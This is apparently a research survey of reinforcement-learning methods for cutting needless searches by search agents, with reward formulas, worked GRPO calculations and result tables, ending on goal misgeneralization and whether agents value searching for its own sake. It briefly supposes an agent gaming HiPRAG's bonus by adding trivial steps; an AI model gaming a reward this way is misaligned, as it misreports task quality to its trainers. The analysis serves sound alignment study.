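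In *ReZero*, Dao and Le (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and rewarded each search after the first to encourage persistence. The agent received this reward only if it finished with an answer in the required format, so it couldn't earn the reward by searching forever. The answer didn't have to be correct, and the reward didn't depend on whether the first search had failed. Dao and Le also made some search results worse during training, which gave the agent more reason to retry.

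ReZero, an agent rewarded for retrying searches, reached a peak accuracy of 46.88% on questions about the Apollo 3 mission, compared with 25% for an agent trained without that reward. But the test set came from only 32 passages. If each supplied one question, the agents answered 15 and 8 questions correctly at their peaks. Both later fell to 0%, ReZero by step 450 and the other agent by step 700. The result suggests that encouraging retries can help a small agent when search results are unreliable, but the experiment was too small and unstable to show that rewarding more searches is generally a good idea.

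### Hard questions attract more searches

Wrong answers tend to follow longer searches, but this doesn't show that searching caused the errors, because hard questions could lead to both. On one test of questions about images, the agent in *VGR-Searcher* averaged 50.7 turns when it was right and 87.2 when it was wrong. Hard questions could also explain repeated queries and the long failed runs on BrowseComp-Plus, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues call "rational continuation under failed retrieval".

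Comparisons between systems don't show whether extra searches help or harm the answer either. *SciExplore* (2026) found that systems that searched more were more accurate on scientific tasks, and concluded that intensive searching is crucial. But among the six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, the most accurate one searched least. In both comparisons, the systems also differed in many other ways.

Chen and colleagues compared the GRPO and KnowGPO agents on the same 500 questions, which makes it possible to hold difficulty fixed.

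| Outcome | Questions | GRPO agent, average turns | KnowGPO agent, average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 103 | 7.03 | 6.33 |
| Only GRPO correct | 89 | 9.51 | 10.36 |
| Only KnowGPO correct | 127 | 11.55 | 9.83 |
| Both wrong | 181 | 11.39 | 10.85 |

Both agents took about four more turns on questions that neither solved than on questions that both solved, which the questions' difficulty could explain. But on questions that only one agent solved, the agent that failed took more turns. Difficulty alone can't explain that gap, since both agents had the same questions. Extra searches may have harmed the answer, as in the "fluffy" example, or the failing agent may have kept searching because it hadn't found the answer.

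Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the agent for an answer after every search, as Soudani and colleagues did, and counting how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Xie and colleagues' test of the fewest searches needed includes only runs that ended with a correct response, so it can measure wasted searches but not harmful ones.

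## Can training cut needless searches without losing accuracy?

Training can remove many needless searches, but it usually lowers accuracy slightly. In the best-controlled experiment, agents made 43% to 67% fewer searches while their average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points, with larger losses on some multi-hop datasets. Penalizing every search works less well because it also discourages searches the agent needs. Some methods have raised accuracy while reducing searches, but they also corrected mistakes the agent made when answering from memory or rewarded it for finding new facts. Almost all of this evidence comes from small models searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

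### A charge for every search

The simplest remedy is to subtract a small amount from the reward for each search. Lin and colleagues tested this version, where n is the number of searches:

r = 1 − 0.05n if the answer is correct, and r = 0 otherwise.

Whether a search still pays depends on how much it helps. Suppose the agent answers correctly with probability p₀ from memory and p₁ after one search, and each search costs λ. Searching earns more on average only if

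p₁(1 − λ) > p₀.

The table applies this rule to three invented cases.

| Correct from memory | Correct after one search | Expected reward, memory | Expected reward, search at a charge of 0.05 | Expected reward, search at a charge of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.855 | 0.72 |
| 88% | 90% | 0.88 | 0.855 | 0.72 |

With a search penalty of 0.05, skipping the search increases the expected reward only in the last case, where it lowers accuracy by two points. With a penalty of 0.20, skipping also increases the expected reward in the second case, where it lowers accuracy by ten points. By this reasoning, a penalty of 0.05 should barely reduce accuracy.

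### Why GRPO turns a small charge into a strong push

As noted earlier, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes differences in scale. If every attempt in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the charge, so attempt i has reward 1 − λnᵢ and its advantage is

Aᵢ = −λ(nᵢ − mean(n)) / (λ · std(n)) = −(nᵢ − mean(n)) / std(n).

The charge λ cancels out. If three of five correct attempts searched once and two didn't search, the searching attempts get −0.82 and the others get +1.22, whether the charge is 0.05 or 0.0005. (The small constant that implementations add to the denominator matters only if the charge is about as tiny as the constant.)

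An advantage of 1.22 is as large as one produced by the difference between right and wrong answers in a group with three correct attempts. A tiny penalty for searching can therefore outweigh the benefit of a useful search. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly from memory 80% of the time and always answers it correctly after one search. With a penalty of 0.05, the average reward is 0.95 for searching and 0.80 for answering from memory, so the agent should search. The table shows the average advantage of the two memory attempts in a group where the other three attempts search.

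| Result of the two memory attempts | How often | Average advantage, no charge | Average advantage, charge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 0 | +1.22 |
| One right | 32% | −0.75 | −0.70 |
| Both wrong | 4% | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Weighted average | | −0.29 | +0.51 |

The charge shifts training from favouring searching to favouring memory, even though memory gives the wrong answer one time in five. A charge of 0.0005 produces almost the same result, about +0.50. In this example, training starts to favour memory once memory is right about 63% of the time, but memory has the higher expected reward only when it is right more than 95% of the time.

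Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would fix the problem in this example. The average advantage of the memory attempts would then be −0.09, so training would favour searching. PPO has no comparison group, so a small search penalty should have a smaller effect in PPO as well. None of the experiments below tests the same penalty with and without the division.

### Agents trained with a fixed charge

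In a preliminary test for SAAS, Tang and colleagues trained an agent with a fixed penalty on search calls. Its searches fell sharply, but it was less accurate than an agent trained with only an outcome reward, and its training collapsed around step 250. They conclude that the penalty suppressed searches the agent needed. They don't give the size of the penalty and show only one run, so it's unclear whether a smaller penalty would have avoided the collapse.

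Lin and colleagues trained agents using GRPO with a search penalty of 0.05. The penalty lowered the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent from 38.1% to 33.2%, and that of a Llama agent of the same size from 40.7% to 36.2%. The Qwen agent lost only 1.7 points on the single-fact dataset PopQA but 6.2 points on MuSiQue, where its accuracy fell from 16.1% to 9.9%.

The Qwen agent penalized for searching learned to use its memory, and skipped searching on 77% of the questions it could answer unaided. But it also skipped searching on many questions it couldn't, and only 36% of its answers from memory were correct. It might have answered some of the rest wrong even with a search, but the drop in overall accuracy shows that many of the skipped searches would have helped.

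Two better-known methods, OTC and R1-Searcher++, also reward correct answers more when the agent searched less. OTC relies only on this reward difference, and Wu and colleagues cite its paper for the risk that a model stops searching even when it needs to. R1-Searcher++ also tries to make later searches unnecessary. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, the agent first imitates examples that separate remembered facts from retrieved ones. During reinforcement learning, the method adds a penalty based on the comparison group. A separate module also rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them, and the model is then trained on the rewritten text. *Smart-Searcher*, apparently the published version of R1-Searcher++, describes the same combination.

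Memorising facts changes which questions a model needs to search for, which a search penalty alone doesn't aim to do. It also risks storing facts that are wrong or will go out of date. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, R1-Searcher++ averaged 62.1% accuracy and the original R1-Searcher 60.6%, but they give no search counts for either. Lin and colleagues call their search penalty "conceptually identical" to the rewards in OTC and R1-Searcher++. They didn't run either method, so their results are evidence against the shared idea but don't measure how well either method performs.

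### Training on questions the model does and doesn't know

A fairer reward would discourage a search only when the model can answer the question without it. In *SEM*, Sha, Cui and Wang (2025) built a training set whose "known" half came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and whose "unknown" half came from MuSiQue.

Their agent must write a first answer, a₁, before it decides whether to search. If it searches, it then writes a second answer, a₂. Provided the format is valid, the reward is:

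- the word overlap between a₁ and the reference answer, if a₁ is good enough and the agent didn't search;
- the word overlap between a₂ and the reference answer, if a₁ was not good enough and the agent searched;
- zero in every other case.

Using the first answer to test what the model knows takes little compute, but the penalty is severe, because an agent that searches to check a correct first answer gets no reward. Suppose the first answer is right with probability p, and a search always finds the right answer. Searching then earns 1 − p on average, because it is rewarded only when the first answer was wrong, while answering without a search earns p. The agent therefore earns more by answering from memory whenever it is more than 50% sure, even though a search would make it certain.

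The trained agents distinguished well between datasets when deciding whether to search. The 7-billion-parameter agent searched on more than 97% of questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue and on 1.8% of questions in MMLU. It also searched on 14.6% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, which it hadn't trained on, while a 14-billion-parameter agent searched on 0.8% of them.

Telling datasets apart is easier than judging whether an individual question needs a search. SEM's 7-billion-parameter agent skipped searching on only 2.5% of HotpotQA questions, but in the Search-R1 experiments an untrained model of this size answered 18% of them from memory, so SEM's agent must have searched on most of the questions it could have answered from memory. Sha and colleagues treat a high search rate on HotpotQA as a success because they assume the model doesn't know the answers.

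SEM's effect on accuracy is unclear because the comparison agent, trained with ReSearch's method, failed to train properly. The 7-billion-parameter version almost never searched, while the 14-billion-parameter version searched on every HotpotQA and MuSiQue question. Even so, the smaller version beat SEM's on GSM8K, by 82.6% to 71.8%.

IKEA also trains on a balanced mix of known and unknown questions, but it uses a milder reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the search-related part as

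- b₊(1 − n/n_max) for a correct answer,
- 0 for a wrong answer without a search,
- b₋ for a wrong answer after at least one search,

where n is the number of searches, n_max is the limit, and b₊ and b₋ set the size of the two bonuses. A correct answer earns most if it took no searches, while a wrong answer earns a consolation bonus if the agent at least tried to search. Under GRPO this produces strong pushes in opposite directions. If every attempt is right, the ones that searched least come out ahead. If every attempt is wrong, the ones that searched come out ahead, however small the bonus.

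Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent with IKEA's reward and compared it with one trained with an outcome-only reward. The IKEA agent was nearly as accurate on single-fact datasets, scoring 41.4% on NQ, compared with 42.7% for the outcome-only agent, and 44.2% on PopQA, compared with 43.9%. But it scored about five points lower on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which are multi-hop datasets. IKEA reduces the bonus for each additional search, including the second and third searches that multi-hop questions often require.

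### Separating the decision from the answer

Lin and colleagues' own method, AdaSearch, doesn't penalise searches. In the first stage, the model practises each question in two separate groups of attempts, one with a prompt that allows searching and one with a prompt that doesn't. Each group has its own outcome reward, so the model keeps practising answers from memory even if searching works better. In the second stage, the model learns to decide whether it can answer a question from memory. The researchers sample several answers from memory to each question, and the correct decision is "yes" if at least half are right and "no" otherwise. The model gets a reward of 1 for the correct decision. In use, it makes this decision first, then answers with the no-search prompt if it decided "yes" and the search prompt if it decided "no".

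Lin and colleagues found that this cut searches by 34% to 38% compared with Search-R1's method. Average accuracy fell from 38.1% to 36.0% for the Qwen agent and from 40.7% to 39.0% for the Llama agent. This balanced searches and accuracy better than the fixed penalty, which produced only slightly fewer searches and lost more than twice as much accuracy. The Qwen agent still lost 4.8 points on NQ, and 55% of the answers it gave from memory were wrong.

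Requiring more than half of the sampled answers to be right made the agents search more and answer more accurately, so the threshold can be set to favor either fewer searches or higher accuracy. AdaSearch controls only the decision to start searching, and its reward does not encourage the agent to stop once it has started.

Labels made before training are less useful. Lin and colleagues also tried a reward that added 0.5 when the agent's decision whether to search matched a label based on what the model knew before training. The Qwen agent's accuracy was 34.1%, close to that of the agent with the fixed penalty. Lin and colleagues suspect the labels became wrong as the model improved, and Tang and colleagues' results below support this.

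### Rewarding individual searches

Other methods base the reward partly on steps within the trajectory. The simplest is β-GRPO, an earlier method from the group that developed HiPRAG. It rewards a correct answer only if the agent's confidence in its search queries, measured by the lowest token probability, exceeds a threshold. This requires no judge or extra attempts. In a 3-billion-parameter agent, it barely reduced over-search, but under-search fell by about seven points and exact-match accuracy rose by about four. Wu and colleagues later counted 2.15 searches per question with β-GRPO, compared with 2.45 with Search-R1.

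HiPRAG judges each step directly, using the standalone-question test for over-search and a fact-checking model for under-search. Its reward is

R = A(1 − λ_f) + λ_f F + λ_p · A · F · (N_corr / N).

A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, F is 1 if the format is valid and 0 otherwise, N is the number of steps, and N_corr is the number of steps that are neither over-searches nor under-searches. In the main experiments, λ_f is 0.2 and λ_p is 0.4. A correct answer in a valid format, with three of its four steps counted in N_corr, therefore gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3, while a wrong answer in a valid format gets 0.2.

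The bonus applies only to correct answers, so the agent can't get it by skipping searches and guessing wrong. But the bonus can still make skipping a useful search the better choice for reward. Suppose the model answers a one-step question correctly from memory with probability q, and a search always finds the answer. Answering from memory gets a reward of 1.4 when right and 0.2 when wrong. Searching gets 1.0 if the test finds that the model already knew the answer, and 1.4 if it didn't. The expected rewards are 0.2 + 1.2q for memory and 1.4 − 0.4q for searching, so memory has the higher expected reward once q exceeds 75%. The agent could also raise its share of well-judged steps by adding trivial steps that need no search, though Wu and colleagues don't report that this happened.

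In practice the method raised accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained six pairs of agents that differed only in whether they received the bonus. With it, accuracy rose by 4.8 to 11.2 points, and both over-search and under-search fell in every pair. They then trained 3-billion-parameter agents with only one half of the bonus:

| Reward | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
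| No bonus | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Bonus for avoiding over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Bonus for avoiding under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Correcting under-search alone produced most of HiPRAG's accuracy gain, while correcting only over-search slightly lowered accuracy and made under-search worse. HiPRAG therefore became more accurate mainly by making fewer mistakes from memory, and reducing over-search contributed little.

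One figure in this table may be a copying error. On each of the seven datasets, the paper lists the same over-search rate for the agent trained only against over-search and the agent trained against both over-search and under-search. Their under-search rates differ, so the more important finding doesn't depend on the doubtful figure.

The judges add about 13% to the training time, plus the fees for commercial models. These models contain more factual knowledge than the agent, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning facts from their verdicts. But accuracy was still 63.4% when Wu and colleagues used 4-billion-parameter judges instead, so the extra knowledge doesn't seem essential.

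### Credit for new facts

In KnowGPO, Chen and colleagues reward each step by the number of needed facts it newly supports. Before training, a language model lists the individual facts needed to answer each question. After every step, a second model checks which of those facts the agent's evidence now supports. The method then compares the step with others that began with the same facts established, including steps from other attempts.

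The final advantage is 70% whole-trajectory advantage and 30% step advantage:

A = 0.7 A_trajectory + 0.3 A_step.

Suppose three searches start with the same known facts, and two find one new fact each while the third finds nothing. Their step advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. If all three belong to correct trajectories with an advantage of +0.82, the combined advantage is +0.78 for each useful search and +0.15 for the useless one. Training still makes the useless search more likely, but by much less than under ordinary GRPO.

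The formula does less to discourage searches made after the agent has all the evidence. These searches find no new facts, so all the searches in the comparison, which leaves out the decision to answer, get a step advantage of zero. In a correct trajectory, each of them still has an advantage of about +0.57. KnowGPO therefore teaches the agent to search productively but gives it no direct signal to stop.

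The results fit this reading. Chen and colleagues compared the two agents on 500 questions, and the average number of turns fell only from 10.2 with GRPO to 9.6 with KnowGPO. Accuracy rose by 2.0 to 5.9 points on four sets of hard research questions. Raising the weight of the step advantage from 30% to 50% lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points, so too much emphasis on individual steps can distract from the final answer.

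The checks run while the next attempts are being generated, so most of the time they take does not lengthen training. In practice, the method is limited more by its need for a reference answer and at least one successful trajectory for every training question.

Two other methods deal more directly with when to stop. AutoSearch, by Sun and colleagues, trains agents with the intermediate-answer test described earlier, so it targets redundant searches and leaves unnecessary first searches in place. ReasonRAG continues from a given step h times and scores the step by

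r = (1/h) Σ vᵢ α^kᵢ,

where vᵢ is the quality of the i-th result, kᵢ is its number of steps, and α is a discount below 1, according to the formula in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*. With α = 0.9, a correct result earns 0.81 after two steps and 0.66 after four. This judges a step by what usually follows from it, which is less sensitive to one lucky outcome, but generating the continuations takes extra compute.

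### Charging only for the excess

SAAS keeps the charge of 0.05 but applies it selectively. Tang and colleagues use the three question labels described earlier to set the charge for an attempt with N searches:

- On a "no search" question, every search costs 0.05.
- On a "need search" question, only searches beyond N_min, the fewest in any correct attempt, cost 0.05 each.
- On an undetermined question, searches are free.

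The search penalty applies only if the answer is fully correct. For example, suppose three of the four search-enabled attempts at a "need search" question are correct, after one, two and three searches. Their rewards are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90, and their advantages are +0.70, +0.58 and +0.45. A reward based only on correctness would give all three the same advantage.

The cancellation described above still occurs in SAAS. If all four search-enabled attempts are correct, even a tiny penalty for searching discourages it at full strength. The labels limit this strong pressure against all searching to questions the model has recently answered from memory at least twice in four attempts. Some of those correct answers will be lucky guesses, and in those cases the method will discourage useful searches.

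Training has two stages. The first uses only an outcome reward, so the agent learns to search well. The second adds a penalty for searching once accuracy on a validation set stops improving. In the 3-billion-parameter run, the average number of searches then fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, with only a brief dip in answer quality and no collapse.

Removing either the two-stage training or the label updates reduced searches slightly but lowered accuracy by several points. With both in place, the 3-billion-parameter agent reached 45.8% accuracy and made 1.13 searches per question. When the search penalty applied from the start, accuracy was 40.9% with 0.95 searches per question. When the labels were fixed before training, accuracy was 42.8% with 1.07 searches.

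### Where SAAS loses accuracy

Tang and colleagues emphasise that SAAS beats HiPRAG by 2.2 points at 3 billion parameters while making 40% fewer searches. But the outcome-only GRPO agent they trained themselves scored higher than both, at 46.5%. This agent is the fairest comparison because it shares SAAS's starting model and training framework.

| Starting model | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, outcome only | Searches, SAAS |
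|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

The averages hide larger losses on multi-hop questions. The next table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter agents by dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, outcome only | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
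| TriviaQA | 73.9% | 74.0% | 2.26 | 0.56 |
| PopQA | 48.0% | 47.4% | 2.40 | 1.01 |
| NQ | 48.3% | 47.8% | 2.32 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA | 57.6% | 53.6% | 3.02 | 0.96 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2% | 45.9% | 3.86 | 1.18 |
| MuSiQue | 25.3% | 22.6% | 3.63 | 1.30 |
| Bamboogle | 48.8% | 49.6% | 3.10 | 1.02 |

On the three single-fact datasets, the agent cut its searches by more than half and lost at most 0.6 points. On HotpotQA it lost 4.0 points and averaged less than one search per question, although these questions usually combine two facts. The search penalty probably removed some useful searches there. The pattern varies by model. The 4-billion-parameter agent lost 3.5 points on HotpotQA but gained 3.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the 3-billion-parameter agent had its largest loss, 2.8 points, on NQ.

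SAAS also leaves many unnecessary searches in place. The 7-billion-parameter agent still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, down from 100%.

Most of the searches SAAS dropped were for facts the model couldn't supply from memory. By the earlier calculation, searches the model could have answered itself fell from about 0.42 per question with the outcome-only agent to about 0.05 with SAAS. That accounts for less than a fifth of the total reduction of 1.97 searches. Yet accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on average, so many of the other dropped searches must have been redundant, repeated or unsuccessful.

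### Removing repeated documents while the agent runs

Some changes need no training. In *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried changing what the search engine returns to an existing 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent. They kept a list of every document the agent had already seen. When a search returned one of these documents, their software replaced it with the next-best new one.

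In the second change tested, GPT-4.1 mini extracts the useful facts from each set of search results and adds them to a running summary that the agent can always see. All versions answered the same 500 questions from HotpotQA and NQ.

| Version | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 46.4% | 2.39 |
| Seen documents removed | 47.8% | 2.50 |
| Running summary | 49.0% | 2.14 |
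| Both | 48.0% | 2.15 |

Removing documents the agent had already seen from its search results made it search slightly more. A repeated query now returns new documents, which makes it less wasteful but gives the agent no reason to stop searching. The agent also answered seven more of the 500 questions correctly, which could be chance.

The test also gives weak evidence that forgetting is not why agents repeat searches. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that if agents search again because they have forgotten what they read, taking the old documents away should lower accuracy, but it didn't. The evidence is weak because the agent's earlier results stay in its transcript, so the change removes only a second copy.

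The running summary cut searches by 10.5%, which suggests that the agent often searches again because it missed the relevant fact the first time. But each search also requires a call to a second, more capable model, so the agent may well cost more to run overall. That model could also have added information from its training, despite instructions to extract only what the documents contain.

### The methods compared

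The table compares each method with its closest baseline. The studies score answers differently, so results are comparable only within a row. For the first three methods, the last column gives the share of answers from memory that were wrong, because Lin and colleagues didn't measure an under-search rate.

| Method | Signal | Extra cost | Searches per question | Accuracy | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
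| Fixed charge, 3B | Number of searches | None | Slightly fewer than AdaSearch | 38.1% → 33.2% | 64% of memory answers wrong |
| IKEA, 3B | Number of searches and whether the answer is right | Balanced training questions | Slightly fewer than AdaSearch | 38.1% → 35.3% | 55% of memory answers wrong |
| AdaSearch, 3B | Success rate from memory | Second training stage, extra decision for each question | Down 34% to 38% | 38.1% → 36.0% | 55% of memory answers wrong |
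| SEM, 7B | Whether the first answer is right | First answer before every search | No sound baseline | No sound baseline | Not measured |
| β-GRPO, 3B | Confidence in the query | Almost none | 2.45 → 2.15 | Up about 4 points | Down about 7 points |
| HiPRAG, 3B | Judged quality of each step | 13% of training time, judge fees | 2.45 → 1.75 | 59.3% → 64.1% | 47.5% → 38.1% |
| SAAS, 7B | Attempts with and without search | Four no-search attempts per question | 2.94 → 0.97 | 50.2% → 48.7% | Not measured |
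| KnowGPO, 8B | New facts found | Fact list and a check after every step | 10.2 → 9.6 turns | Up 2.0 to 5.9 points | Not measured |
| Removing seen documents, 7B | None (no training) | Almost none | 2.39 → 2.50 | 46.4% → 47.8% | Not measured |
| Running summary, 7B | None (no training) | One model call per search | 2.39 → 2.14 | 46.4% → 49.0% | Not measured |

SAAS had the largest measured reduction in searches, and HiPRAG has the best evidence of reducing both over-search and under-search. But these rankings depend on who ran the test, since Tang and colleagues found that HiPRAG searched more than Search-R1.

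### Results beyond small models and Wikipedia

The results for the fixed charge, IKEA, AdaSearch, β-GRPO, HiPRAG, SAAS and both run-time changes all come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters that searched Wikipedia. SEM used models with up to 14 billion parameters and included exam and arithmetic questions, but it also searched only Wikipedia. Newer work often keeps the same setting. For example, *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) trains models with 4 and 7 billion parameters in Search-R1's search environment. For each baseline agent, it reports the saved version with the highest accuracy on the test datasets. This makes the baseline scores slightly optimistic and ignores how much each version searches.

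KnowGPO is the main exception, because its 8-billion-parameter agent answered hard research questions over many turns. The DeLoop training described earlier also carried over to such questions, but it targets only exact repeats. Neither shows that a much larger agent can learn to skip searches for facts it could recall without them.

An agent trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia also gets no practice at noticing that a remembered fact may be out of date, so skipping searches is riskier on the live web than these results suggest.

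## Has the agent come to value searching for its own sake?

There is no good evidence that search agents value searching for its own sake, but the experiments that could rule it out have been done on other kinds of model. Alignment researchers care about the question because training might turn a useful step into a goal that the agent pursues even when it no longer helps. Over-search could be a small example of this, but it has simpler explanations, and most results fit several of them.

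### When a means becomes a goal

An agent can value something instrumentally, for what it leads to, or intrinsically, for itself. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models value things instrumentally, using simple scenarios in which one starting situation might have a 70% chance of ending well and another a 20% chance. A model values the starting situations instrumentally if its ratings of them follow from its ratings of the endings. By the same logic, an agent values searching intrinsically if it rates a search more highly than the resulting answers justify.

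Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that seemed to make this mistake. In their maze game, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned reward only for opening them. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

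Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the model must be capable of the intended task, but they don't require it to represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" includes an example that closely resembles over-search, though it involved no reinforcement learning. The language model Gopher was prompted with ten example dialogues in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When it was then given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Every example had included questions to the user, and the model kept asking them.

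Ordinary over-search doesn't meet either definition, because an agent with an outcome reward loses no reward by searching. It is closer to a badly specified reward, since developers wanted fewer searches but didn't include that in the reward. Over-search would become a candidate for goal misgeneralization if the agent kept searching when doing so lowered its score.

### Turner's argument about reward

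Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent rewarded only for correct answers doesn't necessarily want correct answers or the reward for them. Reward makes the behaviour that earned it more likely, whether or not the agent thinks about reward or wants it. Training also favours anything that reliably accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a training environment is always the only red object, selecting agents that reach the goal also selects agents that reach red objects.

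The same argument applies to searching if nearly every rewarded trajectory contains a search, but it doesn't establish whether the result is a habit or a preference. In the essay, Turner reasons from how training works and reports no experiments. The argument covers algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE, but Turner says the effect of starting from a pretrained language model, as search agents do, still needs analysis.

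### Four readings of over-search

A simple rule helps to separate the possible explanations. Suppose an agent searches whenever

g + v > c,

where g is the reward it expects to gain from the search, c is the price of the search, and v is the value it places on searching itself. Over-search then has four possible readings:

- **Indifference:** g, v and c are all zero, so the agent has no reason to search and no reason not to.
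- **Habit:** the agent searches because the situation resembles those in which it searched during training. It doesn't weigh gains against costs, so the rule doesn't apply.
- **Reasonable check:** the agent is unsure of its answer, so g is above zero, but v is zero.
- **Learned preference:** v is above zero, so the agent will search even if it expects to gain nothing.

The table shows what each interpretation predicts for searches that can't improve the answer. The predictions apply when researchers tell the agent about the new conditions but don't train it further.

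| Reading | Searches have a stated price | Answer is already in the prompt | Search tool is known to be useless | Searching lowers the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Stops at any price | May continue, since it is free | May continue, since it is free | Stops |
| Habit | Little change | Continues if the prompt looks familiar | Continues if the prompt looks familiar | Little change |
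| Reasonable check | Stops when the price exceeds the expected gain | Stops if the agent trusts the answer | Stops | Stops when the loss exceeds the expected gain |
| Learned preference | Continues up to some price | Continues | Continues if the agent values the act of searching, not just new information | Continues up to some loss |

A penalty for searching can't by itself show whether an agent values searching or mistakenly expects it to help, because researchers can't observe g directly. Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points, and an agent loses 5 points by searching for something it always remembers correctly. It may value searching, or it may wrongly believe that the search has more than a 5% chance of correcting its answer. Putting the answer in the prompt, or showing the agent that the tool is broken, should bring g close to zero.

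Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that could separate habit from preference. They treat a trajectory τ as goal-directed if

Σ p(τ|R) η(R) > Σ p(τ|d) η(d).

The left side is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards. The right side is its probability if the agent is following some fixed pattern of behaviour d, averaged over possible patterns. The weights η reflect how plausible each reward or pattern is before the trajectory is observed. In a small grid, the test correctly classed an agent that headed for the wrong place as goal-directed and an agent that got stuck as not goal-directed. But according to the paper, the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. A search agent has far more possible queries than an agent on a grid has moves.

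### Results that fit several readings

When small agents are trained with an outcome reward, they search on nearly every question they could answer from memory. Habit, preference or uncertainty could each produce this. Indifference could also allow it, but we would expect an indifferent agent to skip some searches, so something else must have made it favour searching.

The drop in searches in the second stage of SAAS doesn't show whether the earlier agent valued searching, either. The new reward penalized searches, so training made them less likely whatever had caused them. Tang and colleagues describe search as the earlier agent's "default behavior", which sounds like a habit, but their result shows only that researchers can retrain the behaviour.

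*VerlTool* (2025) provides some evidence against a general preference for using tools. During reinforcement learning, an agent that could run database queries soon used that tool less, because it could answer most straightforward requests without it. An agent trained for deep research used its search tools much more. These results don't rule out a preference for searching in particular, since the agents had different tasks and only one task required search.

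Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that models overuse tools because they misjudge what they know. They estimated each model's knowledge of maths problems from 1,024 attempts without tools. When it had tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it had solved in more than 90% of those attempts, and often made none on problems it had solved in less than 20%. Reasonable checking would not explain this pattern well unless the model has little idea which of its answers are reliable. Such a model would overestimate g on easy problems, so its behaviour could look like a preference for using tools.

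They also found that models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools made 1.42 calls per easy problem, compared with 0.86 for general open models. The two groups contained different models, so training may not explain the whole difference. Changing the reward cut tool calls by more than 60% without reducing accuracy, but this involved retraining, so it has the same limitation as the SAAS result.

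The closest evidence for the case where the answer is already available comes from Pagadala and colleagues, whose agents kept searching after receiving the decisive passages. But the agents were not penalised for searching, and they may not have trusted the passages or recognised that they were sufficient.

### Changing the price without retraining

*ZebraArena* (Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) varied the cost of information without retraining the models. The models solved logic puzzles about who lives in which house and had to query a tool for missing clues. The researchers could calculate whether each query ruled out any remaining solutions.

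On medium-sized puzzles with four missing clues, GPT-5 normally averaged 14.9 queries, of which 7.5 ruled out no solutions. When the prompt gave it a budget of 15 queries, slightly more than it already used, it averaged 8.5, of which only 1.1 ruled out no solutions. The software didn't enforce the budget. The number of queries that did rule out solutions stayed at 7.4, and GPT-5 solved every puzzle in both conditions.

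This result is evidence against GPT-5 having a fixed habit of querying or a strong preference for it. It fits indifference well, because the model dropped unhelpful queries as soon as the prompt suggested a downside to making them. But the budget prompt also included an instruction to avoid redundant queries, which alone could explain the drop. Some of the dropped queries, though they ruled nothing out, may also have saved the model the effort of deducing the answers from the clues it had.

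A second experiment set a price in tokens for each query and told the models to solve the puzzle at the lowest total cost. This is a cleaner test because the printed prompt contains the same advice at every price. The table shows the results for four missing clues, with both types of query at the same price.

| Price per query | Gemini 2.5 Flash, queries | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy | Qwen3-235B, queries | Qwen3-235B, accuracy |
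|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 17.0 | 71.4% | 9.3 | 78.0% |
| Low (250 for Gemini, 125 for Qwen) | 14.3 | 54.8% | 8.2 | 66.5% |
| Medium (500, 250) | 13.2 | 56.9% | 8.6 | 65.3% |
| High (1,000, 500) | 13.1 | 53.5% | 7.8 | 68.8% |

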